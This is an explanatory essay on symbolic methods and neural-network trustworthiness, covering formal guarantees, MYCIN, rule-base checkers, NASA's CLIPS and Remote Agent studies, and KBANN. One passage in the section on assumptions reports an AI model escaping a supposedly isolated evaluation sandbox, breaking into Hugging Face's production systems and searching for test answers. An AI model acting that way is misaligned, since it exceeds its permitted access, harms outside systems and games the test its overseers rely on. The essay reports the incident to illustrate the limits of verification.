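# The recurring promise that symbolic methods would make neural networks trustworthy

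## What was promised and what a guarantee can say

A neural network is a computer system whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. A symbolic system works on explicit rules, logical formulas or program code whose meaning people have defined. Since the 1970s researchers have claimed that rules, logic or proof would make artificial intelligence reliable. Since the late 1980s many have claimed more narrowly that adding a symbolic component to a neural network would make the network trustworthy. Hybrid systems combine the two, and researchers who study them usually call their field neuro-symbolic AI.

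A symbolic controller for a car's brakes could consist of a single rule: if an obstacle is nearer than 20 metres and the car is travelling faster than 10 metres per second, then brake. An engineer would choose both numbers and could justify them. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, consisted largely of if-then rules like this one.

A neural controller takes the same two readings, the speed v and the distance d, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A very small one might compute

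b = max(0, 0.5v − 0.25d + 2)

where b is the braking it commands, in metres per second squared. Nobody picked 0.5, −0.25 or 2. A training procedure started from random values and adjusted them, over thousands of recorded stops, until the output came close to what good drivers had done. A working network chains together many layers of such units, with millions or billions of weights, and its input is more likely to be raw camera pixels than two tidy readings.

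Anyone can work out what the controller will do when it has three weights, but nobody can when it has a billion. This was the symbolic side's main complaint against neural networks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it the "Problem of Opacity" in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), meaning that nothing outside the network has access to the knowledge in its coefficients.

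Supporters of networks had an equally good complaint about rules. The braking rule above does not help a car travelling at 40 metres per second with an obstacle 21 metres ahead. The obvious fix is to add another rule. Minsky, who criticised both camps, observed that this usually works well at first, but as rules accumulate, each new one is more likely to interact with the others in ways the programmer did not expect.

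Minsky proposed building systems from both symbolic and neural parts. He wanted these systems for their abilities, and he blamed the rigidity of symbolic AI on its researchers' "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability". The promise of trustworthiness adds the claim that the symbolic part's clarity and proofs will carry over to the whole system. D'Avila Garcez (2025) argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* that extracting knowledge from a network lets people control its learning "in ways that can offer correctness or fairness guarantees". In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, a joint statement by seventeen researchers, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) present sound symbolic reasoning as the principled remedy for language models' fabrications.

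In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a Communications of the ACM news feature from about 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw no need for a special mechanism for symbols and expected more general training to remove many of the known weaknesses. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) found "a plethora of claims" about trustworthiness but no full empirical study of them across several kinds of assurance.

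Part of the difficulty is that "trustworthy" covers both readability and correct behaviour, and a system can easily have one without the other. The braking rule is readable but fails at 21 metres. A proof can establish a property of a network even when nobody can read the network itself.

### Where the symbolic component sits

Engineers can put the symbolic part in several positions relative to the network, and the position largely decides what anyone could hope to prove.

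Rules can be added to a neural network before or during training. D'Avila Garcez describes algorithms that translate a set of rules into a network's architecture and starting weights, so that training begins from what experts already believe. The training data can then override the rules, which helps if they are wrong but means the trained network may not follow them. Another method turns a rule into a penalty, which is added to the network's error score during training whenever its output breaks the rule. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging a behaviour with penalties from enforcing it. They note that penalties permit trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs. Some rules hold by construction. For example, the max(0, …) in the braking formula prevents the command from going negative,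 whatever weights the network learns.

Rule extraction derives readable rules or a decision tree from a trained network, and fidelity measures how often the result gives the same answer as the network. Researchers can also try to prove a property of the trained network's weights directly.

A symbolic part can also sit outside the network as a runtime monitor, a conventional program that checks the system as it runs and intervenes when some condition fails. In the car, a monitor might apply full brakes whenever the obstacle comes too close, no matter what the network commands. A shield is a monitor that a tool builds automatically from a formal specification, a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the network. But a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, as Marra and colleagues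 point out. If the monitor in the car receives a false distance reading, it may not brake in time.

Finally, the symbolic part can come after the network in a pipeline. For example, the network labels a camera image "pedestrian" or "red light", and logical rules determine from the labels whether to stop. The rules are applied exactly, but the labels may not mean what their names suggest. When a system reaches right answers through symbols with unintended meanings, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A language model that sends a proof it wrote to a proof checker, or that calls a solver, is also this kind of pipeline.

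One finer classification, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, began with six categories and later grew to eight, according to *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025). *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that neurosymbolic AI still has no generally accepted formal definition.

### The form of a guarantee

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the formal version as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The answer is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, which reads "in environment E, system M satisfies property P". With the inputs and assumptions spelled out, a guarantee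 has this form:

*For all inputs in a set X, under assumptions A, system M satisfies property P.*

The braking network is small enough to show a guarantee in full. Let X be every speed from 10 to 20 metres per second combined with every distance from 0 to 20 metres. Let P be "the braking command is at least 2". The formula rises with speed and falls with distance, so its lowest value in X is at the lowest speed and the greatest distance, where it gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 + 2 = 2. This one calculation proves that P holds for all of the infinitely many pairs in X. A million test drives could not prove it, because an untested pair might still violate P. If P were "the braking command is at least 3", the same calculation would give a counterexample.

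For a real network, the set X is hard to specify. A pedestrian detector has to work on images of real streets, which are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and nobody knows how to write down a definition of that part. Wing suggests proving properties over a specified class of data distributions, but raises the concern that specifying unseen data may require the same assumptions that went into building the model.

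Larger proofs need software to find or check them. A checker is sound if everything it declares proved is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Neither property is enough alone, since a checker could be sound by rejecting every claim or complete by accepting every claim. In practice people give up completeness first. For example, a checker that estimates each term of a formula separately can show only that x − x lies between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. That is true, but too weak to prove that the result is always 0. Incompleteness of this kind takes extra work to deal with and leaves some good systems without a certificate. Unsoundness is worse, because it can lead to a bad system being certified.

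### Four questions about any guarantee

A guarantee can be entirely correct and still disappoint the people who rely on it. Four questions find out where:

1. Is P what people want?
2. Does A hold in use?
3. Is the system that someone proved the system that runs?
4. How much of the task does P cover?

The braking proof already has trouble with P. Constant braking of 2 metres per second squared takes 25 metres to stop a car from 10 metres per second, and the obstacle may be 20 metres away. The theorem is true but does not by itself rule out a collision. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a neater example. A programmer specifies that a program, given a number C, must produce A and B such that A × B = C, then writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1 as an answer and gets −1 and −14. Smith concluded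 that such proofs establish only the "relative consistency" of two formal descriptions, the program and the specification. He also granted that they are useful, because trying to construct one often reveals mistakes of this sort.

Engineers therefore pair verification with validation, which means checking that a system does what its users need, regardless of its specification. In 1984 Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", a formulation repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. No proof answers the second question, which is especially hard for learned components because people usually train a network when they cannot write down what they want. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying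 the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. That is much easier to write, but it makes the proof depend on more assumptions about the world.

A guarantee can also fail because one of its assumptions is false. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. Smith argues that a correctness proof would probably not have helped, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call this the model gap and give a recent example. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a flaw in a test environment that was assumed to be isolated. It reached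 the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that such gaps are closed, because a more detailed model of the world could have gaps too.

The best practice is to list the assumptions and then check them. *What the Proofs Assume* does this for seL4, an operating-system kernel with unusually thorough correctness proofs. The list includes hardware that works as specified, about 340 lines of correct assembly code on one type of processor, and no device that overwrites the kernel's memory. *What the Proofs Assume* presents the list as a strength, because it reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific items. Seshia and colleagues add that a system should monitor its own assumptions while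 it runs. Work on learned systems has been less careful. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) catalogued 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in 104 papers on machines under computer control, and found few assumptions specific to the neural parts.

The third question becomes important when somebody changes the system. Suppose an engineer rounds the braking network's weights to one decimal place to save memory. The −0.25 becomes −0.3, and the command at 10 metres per second and 20 metres drops from 2 to 1. The proof still holds for the original network, but the car no longer uses that network. Retraining has the same effect. Rule extraction has a similar problem even when nobody changes the network, because a property proved of the extracted rules holds for the network only where the two agree. At 95% fidelity, the proof leaves one input in twenty uncovered.

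Ordinary software has this problem too. In 2009 the seL4 team had proved only that the kernel's C code matched its specification, so users had to trust the compiler that turns C into machine code. A later proof covered the machine code. Even now the proofs hold only for particular configurations, and June Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users that downloading seL4 does not mean they have a verified kernel. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the proofs concern the specification, but ChatGPT wrote the code and no proof connects the two. Checks built into the program add some confidence, but they catch violations only on the paths that are executed.

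Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a guarantee can hold and still leave out something important. The computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri, interviewed by Communications of the ACM, wants banking software that contains neural networks to keep an old invariant, that money leaving one account always appears in another. This property is good and provable, but it doesn't show that the customer asked for the transfer. The seL4 proof of confidentiality likewise covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing, so an attacker may still be able to infer secrets from how long operations take.

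Krentsel and colleagues describe a case where a proof can fully establish a property. An 8-bit adder must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of its 65,536 input pairs. The requirement is exact and the model contains every input, so the proof leaves no case unchecked. Timing, power consumption and behaviour under heat would each need a separate specification. Most of what people want from a language model lies at the other extreme. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to find new algorithms for running machine-learning systems, can prove that a faster way of generating text samples from exactly the same distribution as the original model. The quality of the answers depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, so it can only be tested with benchmarks.

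## Expert systems and the checking of their rules, 1970s to 2001

Researchers first tried out the promise on expert systems, which contained no neural network. An expert system draws conclusions from a rule base, a collection of if-then rules that its builders write after questioning human experts. A separate program, the inference engine, decides which rules to apply and when. If rules alone could make a system trustworthy, expert systems should have been trustworthy, because they had no learned weights to obscure how they worked.

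### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Stanford University's MYCIN helped doctors choose antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test) and its shape is coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. MYCIN stored the rule as a short expression in the programming language Lisp. The developers built all the rules from a library of 60 standard components and gave each component an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English for its users.

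The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition.

The inference engine worked backwards from a goal. If the goal was to identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could do so and checked their conditions. If it could not yet settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and tried further rules or prompted the doctor for the answer.

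In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that it was trying to determine the organism's category and displayed Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions had already been met, because the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. In response to a second WHY, MYCIN explained that Rule 003 used the category to work out the organism's identity.

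HOW went in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027 and a certainty of 0.8. This condition had the lowest certainty of those established, so Rule 037 could support its conclusion with a strength of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When the doctor asked about the Gram stain, MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the question's number.

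MYCIN built these answers from a record of the rules it had tried, so they were faithful to its reasoning. Researchers who later extracted rules from neural networks hoped to recover this kind of readability. But when WHY displayed a rule, such as Rule 037, it gave no reason to believe the rule. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers acknowledged that its rules did not distinguish causes from definitions or chance associations. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" had the same form as a rule based on an accidental surplus of left-handed patients at one hospital. Clancey, one of the developers, had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and decided more than a decade later that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

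### Good advice that nobody used

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested whether the program's rules gave good advice by comparing MYCIN with doctors. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the hospital's doctors had actually given were a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written which or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

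The evaluators judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The nine human prescribers ranged from 30% for the student to 62.5% for the highest-rated faculty member, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN was one of five prescribers that covered the treatable pathogen in every case. The hospital's own doctors did too, but they used more drugs. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

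This was an impressive result, although MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. A majority of evaluators approved of MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the treatment the patients actually received. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases their main limitation. MYCIN also benefited from summaries by people who had already examined the patients and recorded the findings.

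The remaining 35% of ratings did not all reflect mistakes by MYCIN, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The study was a careful validation, but nobody could have verified MYCIN against a specification of correct treatment, because the experts had not agreed on one.

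Even so, doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why. MYCIN's developers could have tested it in a clinic with little extra work, but they expected doctors to reject it. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. In addition, two of the project's medical experts were leaving, funding was hard to find, and the developers preferred to work on a new system. By late 1978 they had stopped active research on MYCIN.

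In the team's 1980 survey, doctors rated the ability to explain reasoning as the most important requirement for a program that gives advice. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but that had not been enough to bring it into clinical use. The developers designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the daily routine of a cancer clinic. It recommended chemotherapy under established treatment plans and went into limited use at Stanford in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen that imitated the paper form they would otherwise have filled in, and they could change the program's recommendation.

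A more fundamental objection to expert systems was that they were brittle. A program that could perform like a specialist within its subject could fail badly, and without warning, just outside it. *Major Lessons from This Work* sets out the conditions that MYCIN's method required. The problem had to be narrow, and it had to fit a "closed world", one that a limited vocabulary could describe completely. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms. If something else was making the patient ill, the program could still only weigh the evidence for the organisms on its list, so its advice could be wrong even if every rule was correct. A human specialist might notice that the case looked odd, but MYCIN could do so only if somebody had written a rule for it.

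An expert system's rules could also become outdated without being altered. Within five years of MYCIN's retirement, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins had transformed the treatment of several common infections, so the rules that had done so well in the evaluation were out of date.

### Looking for mistakes in the rules

Rule bases had a clear advantage over networks in that software could search them for mistakes. In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that used the uniform format of ONCOCIN's rules to detect some common errors automatically while the developers were still adding to the rule base. A later version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, divides the verification of an expert system into checking that the rule base is correct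 and checking that the program interprets and applies it correctly. The ONCOCIN checker addressed the first task.

Other groups built similar tools. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes Lockheed's CHECK program, which looked for redundant, conflicting and circular rules, among other problems. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* lists four kinds of anomaly that a tool called COVER could find. All four can occur in rules for driving a car.

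Redundancy means that somebody could delete part of the rule base without changing what the system does:

```
if the obstacle is near and the road is wet, then brake
if the obstacle is near, then brake
```

The first rule adds nothing, because the second already applies on wet roads. A redundant rule does no harm by itself, but it often points to a mistake. Whoever wrote the rules may have meant the car to brake earlier when the road is wet.

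Conflict means that a valid input can lead to incompatible conclusions:

```
if the obstacle is near, then brake
if another car is close behind, then do not brake
```

Both conditions can hold at once. A tool can find this conflict only if someone specifies that the conditions can coincide and that the two actions are incompatible.

Circularity means that a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point:

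```
if the road is icy, then the tyres are slipping
if the tyres are slipping, then the road is icy
```

An engine that works backwards, as MYCIN's did, could check for ice by checking for slipping, then check for slipping by checking for ice, and never finish.

Deficiency means that no rule covers some valid input:

```
if the light is red, then stop
if the light is green, then go
```

The rules here do not cover an amber light. A checker can find the gap only if someone has listed amber as a possible input.

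The most thorough way to look for conflicts and deficiencies is to try every combination of inputs. Ten yes-or-no conditions have only 1,024 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. Faster tools compare rules two at a time, so they miss anomalies that appear only when several rules interact.

A rule base can pass all four checks and still be dangerous:

```
if the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres, then brake
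if the obstacle is 20 metres away or farther, then do not brake
```

Every distance triggers exactly one of these two rules. Neither is redundant, they never contradict each other, and they are not circular, so they pass the checks. But a fast car will not brake for an obstacle 21 metres ahead. The rules would also pass if their actions were swapped, so that the car braked only when the road was clear. The checks compare the rules only with each other and with a list of possible inputs, not with actual driving conditions.

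These tools were still useful. Preece reports that COVER found real and potentially serious faults in each of four independently developed systems. One was DISPLAN, a health-care planning system from the UK Health Service with a knowledge base of 405 rules and other objects. COVER found 5 redundancies, 40 conflicts, 4 circularities and 17 deficiencies in it.

### Rules that worked only in the right order

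The second job, checking how the engine applies the rules, turned out to matter just as much. The most detailed evidence comes from Rushby and Crow's *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990). They examined a prototype for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly freely in space. The unit had two sets of control electronics, side A and side B. If one failed, the astronaut had to work out which, and the prototype attempted to automate this.

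The prototype compared the astronaut's command with the thrusters that the electronics had selected. If they did not match, it tested both sides in a backup mode and switched to one that worked. It had 104 rules, 73 of which recorded the correct thrusters for each command. It was written in CLIPS, a language for expert systems from NASA's Johnson Space Center.

CLIPS works forwards from a list of facts. It picks a rule whose conditions match the list, carries out the rule's actions, which can add or remove facts, and then repeats the process. When several rules match, it gives precedence to those with a higher priority number and those triggered by newer facts. Some ties remain, and the CLIPS documentation stated that the order in which tied rules would run was not guaranteed.

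Rushby and Crow found that the prototype went into an infinite loop when the astronaut gave no command. No thruster should fire in that situation, and the program could not have reported one that did. When the astronaut gave two commands at once, such as a rotation and a downward movement, no test rule matched, and the program reported normal operation without having tested anything. The real backpack accepted combined commands. The developers had written down their assumption that commands would come one at a time, but they had not made the program check it.

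The problem with the order of the rules was harder to find. Once the program had flagged side A as suspect, the rules that tested it in backup mode and a recovery rule that declared it good could match at the same time. The tests had to come first, but nothing in the rules ensured this. The program worked only because the test rules stood earlier in the file and this version of CLIPS happened to run earlier rules first. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules and gave the program a side A that was faulty in both modes, the program flagged side A as suspect but then declared it good without testing it.

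They discovered this while trying to verify the program. Their plan was to prove properties that would hold however CLIPS broke its ties. Let W be the current list of facts, W₀ the initial list, and I a condition that should always be true of the list. It is enough to prove two things:

I(W₀) is true, and

for every list W and every rule k that matches it, if I(W) is true then I(apply(k, W)) is true.

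The second line means that no rule can turn an acceptable list into an unacceptable one, so the order of the rules cannot matter. Rushby and Crow wanted to show in a similar way that the program always followed its intended sequence of tests, but they could not, and experiments with CLIPS revealed why. Ordinary tests of the original program would probably have missed the problem, because the order was right on that version of CLIPS.

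This finding undermined one of the main arguments for rules. Advocates described rule languages as declarative, meaning that people can understand the rules without considering how a computer executes them. MYCIN's developers had intended each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could understand or modify independently of the others. Rushby and Crow quoted a claim from another paper that programmers could change a rule base "without worrying about the flow of control or execution sequences". They called the claim that rule languages are declarative "a dangerous delusion". They had studied the prototype's rules exhaustively and still could not explain its behavior until they experimented with the engine.

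To test their understanding, Rushby and Crow rewrote most of the prototype in BASIC, a simple conventional programming language. Their version took about 100 lines, compared with 1,467 for the 97 CLIPS rules it replaced. The BASIC version was easier to follow and explicitly rejected multiple commands, and writing it helped them see how poorly the original handled such commands. It was only a proof of concept, though, and they had not tested every command.

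Rushby and Crow also acknowledged limits to their criticism. The prototype was built as a demonstration and had not been tested exhaustively. They judged that it was "not AI software in any meaningful sense", because it followed a fixed procedure and looked up the right answers, without the heuristic search typical of expert systems. A fixed procedure depends on the order of its steps, so it is a bad match for a language that leaves the order implicit. They accepted that the order in which rules fire is generally unimportant for more suitable problems. MYCIN's developers believed that other ways of controlling its rules would have given logically equivalent reasoning, and nothing in the NASA study contradicts them. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that people can understand rules without understanding the engine. Rushby and Crow suspected that there were more counterexamples,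 since most of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were procedures of the same kind.

### How many faults the checks caught

In the NASA prototype, CLIPS's own checking tool helped find a duplicated rule name and a misspelled fact. Finding the three serious faults required testing and close study of how the program ran. Rushby and Crow examined only one system in this study, and they could not know how many faults they had missed. Seeding gives a better measure. Researchers insert known faults into a system and count how many each method finds. Preece looked for evidence of how well checking methods worked and found only five studies, including Rushby and Crow's and the one that tested COVER. The other three used seeded faults.

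The tools did worst at the University of Minnesota, where researchers planted faults in a 41-rule expert system for chip manufacturing. A simple checker found 38% of the faults from the specification stage, 27% from the design stage and 19% from implementation. Testing the system against its intended functions found 75%, 92% and 62%, respectively. Preece thought this comparison was unfair to the tools because the checker could only compare pairs of rules and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which real expert systems rarely are.

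The tools did much better in a controlled experiment by the American company SAIC on two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and domain experts searched for seeded faults, some with a checking tool and some by reading alone. The groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time and raised half as many false alarms. Those who used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the seeded faults, and those who used a simulated, more advanced tool found 69%. This is good evidence that the tools helped people, although even those with the better tool missed almost a third of the faults. The experiment did not compare the tools with testing.

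At the University of Savoie, researchers seeded faults into three versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing faults in aerospace equipment. One tool checked for redundancy and conflict, another checked for deficiency, and a third generated test cases. Each tool alone could be relied on to find only 27% to 35% of the seeded faults, but together they found at least 61% in every version. Each tool caught faults that the others missed, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool.

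Preece concluded that developers should combine methods, and that each method studied was effective enough to be worth using. But the studies used different systems, tools and kinds of fault, and Preece considered it almost impossible to combine their results. Preece knew of no data on the effectiveness of formal proof, the method for which the strongest claims were made.

### Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was a program for controlling a spacecraft without instructions from the ground. One part planned the spacecraft's activities, a second diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. All three were symbolic software. NASA planned to try the program on Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in October 1998.

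Programs that run several tasks at once are hard to test because the result can depend on timing. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a test run tries just one. A model checker explores all the orders by searching every state that a simplified, finite model of the program can reach. If a required property fails, the checker prints a counterexample.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a team at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the Executive in April and May 1997. The Executive's tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft with locks, so that one task cannot switch a camera off while another is using it. The team checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition stops if that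 condition breaks. They spent about twelve person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model, after which each SPIN search took at most 20 seconds.

The work uncovered five errors, four of them dangerous faults of timing and one a harmless inefficiency. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001), in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, later published the study in a software engineering journal. One of the errors was in a monitoring task that slept until something changed:

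1. The monitor checks the locks and finds everything in order.
2. It sees that no new event has arrived, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a lock's condition breaks and a wake-up signal goes out.
4. The monitor, which is not yet asleep, misses the signal. It then goes to sleep, and the broken condition goes unnoticed.

The team recommended making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

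Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of May 17, 1999. Early the next day, after it had achieved 70% of its objectives, the Executive stopped responding to its plan. Two tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. A signal had arrived between a task's check and its sleep, which was the same error as in 1997 but in a different place. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never produced the deadlock. The engineers found the cause the same day, and on Friday they ran a shorter scenario that completed the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix, but the mission chose not to send it to the spacecraft because it was insufficiently tested and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

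The model checking had missed this error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, and nobody extended the analysis to it. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had set out to evaluate the method, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole Executive. Even for the code they did examine, a clean result would not have guaranteed correctness, because they had simplified the program by hand without proving that the model kept all of the program's errors.

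After the failure, the Ames team tested whether their tools could have found the deadlock. They had the source code, but knew only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Over one weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a small model of them in Java. A new tool, Java PathFinder, translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock. People in both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, so they had some idea what to look for.

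## Putting rules into networks and taking them out, from 1988

Expert systems could explain their conclusions, but people had to write every rule. Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replaced the handwritten rules with a neural network. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) described MACIE, a program that stored its knowledge in a table of whole-number weights learned from examples. Like the expert system MYCIN, it could ask the user for missing facts and justify its answers with if-then rules, "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base".

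One of Gallant's examples shows where such rules can come from. MACIE has to choose among three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, using three facts, V1, V2 and V3. A true fact counts as +1 and a false one as −1, and the conclusion with the highest score wins:

```
G1 = −1 + 2·V1 + 2·V2 + 5·V3
G2 = −2 + 2·V1 − 1·V2 − 5·V3
G3 =  1 + 3·V1 + 3·V2 − 4·V3
```

Suppose V2 is true and V1 and V3 are still unknown. G3 is then at 4 and G2 at −3, a lead of 7. V1 and V3 can each change that lead by at most 1, so G2 cannot win. The rule "If V2 is true, then not G2" therefore holds for the network on every input, although nobody wrote it. MACIE next prompts the user for V3, which settles the choice between G1 and G3.

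Gallant also tried the method on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. An engineer might write a rule that reports a hydrogen fault whenever a hydrogen gauge shows a problem. Gallant considered such a rule brittle, because other readings might show that the gauge was wrong. The trained network weighed all eight readings together. It gave the right diagnosis in about 810 of 1,000 noisy cases, compared with 513 for always choosing the most common diagnosis. Gallant doubted that anyone could build a comparable system by hand, but did not test this. The test cases came from the same description of the factory as the training cases.

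In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik wrote that people can hardly be "confident in the reliability of a network" used on a real problem if its decisions come without explanations. They proposed to explain the decisions by extracting rules from the network after training.

### From rules to a network

Towell and Shavlik worked on KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) at the University of Wisconsin. In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1994), Shavlik divides this kind of work into three steps: inserting rules into a network, refining them by training, and extracting the improved rules.

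A rule for a car's brakes can illustrate all three:

```
if the obstacle is near and the car is fast, then brake
```

KBANN creates a unit for "brake" and gives it strong links from "near" and "fast". The unit adds up the weights of the conditions that are true and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, it switches on only when both conditions are true, because together they give 8 and either alone gives 4. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN builds a unit for each and connects them to another unit that any one of them can switch on. If one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, the first rule's unit feeds the second's. The network's layout therefore follows the structure of the rules, and before training it gives the same answers as they do.

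KBANN also adds weak links from inputs that the rules ignore, such as "the road is wet". A standard training algorithm then adjusts all the weights and thresholds to fit a set of examples. Suppose that the weights end up at 5 for "near", 3 for "fast" and 2.5 for "wet", with a threshold of 7. A near obstacle and a fast car give 8, and a near obstacle and a wet road give 7.5, so either pair switches the brakes on. A fast car on a wet road with nothing ahead gives only 5.5. Training has corrected the original rule, and the correction can be written out:

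```
if the obstacle is near and the car is fast, then brake
if the obstacle is near and the road is wet, then brake
```

According to Shavlik, several groups found that networks that started from rules often trained faster and did better on new examples than networks that started from random weights. Training can override the original rules, so Shavlik recommended pulling the weights back towards their initial values. This makes the network more likely to preserve the rules but does not guarantee it.

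Inserting rules could also prevent a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used an artificial task in which an item belongs to a category if exactly two of its six features have particular values. They gave KBANN fifteen slightly wrong versions of this rule. With eight of them, the network learned the right concept and the extraction method recovered the correct rule, but with the other seven, the network could not learn even its training examples. An ordinary network starting from random weights learned the concept reliably from 47% of the 432 possible cases.

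### Two out of three

Real units can have dozens of links with many different weights, so their rules are harder to read than those of the braking unit. Towell and Shavlik therefore looked for rules of the form "if N of these M conditions are true". Their 1991 paper illustrates this with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G. After training, the links from A, C and F have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1.

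The method first groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average. Here the three strong links become 6.1 and the four weak ones 1.1. It then checks whether each group can make any difference, given the unit's threshold of 10.9:

```
one strong link and all four weak ones:  6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5   (off)
two strong links and no weak ones:       2 × 6.1       = 12.2   (on)
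```

The weak links can never change the outcome, because two strong inputs switch the unit on without them and one strong input isn't enough even with them. The method deletes them, leaving a single rule: the unit switches on if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true. In less tidy cases, the method also deletes groups of links that never mattered for any training example, then retrains the thresholds to compensate. Those deletions are a matter of judgement, since a group that made no difference in training could still matter for a new input.

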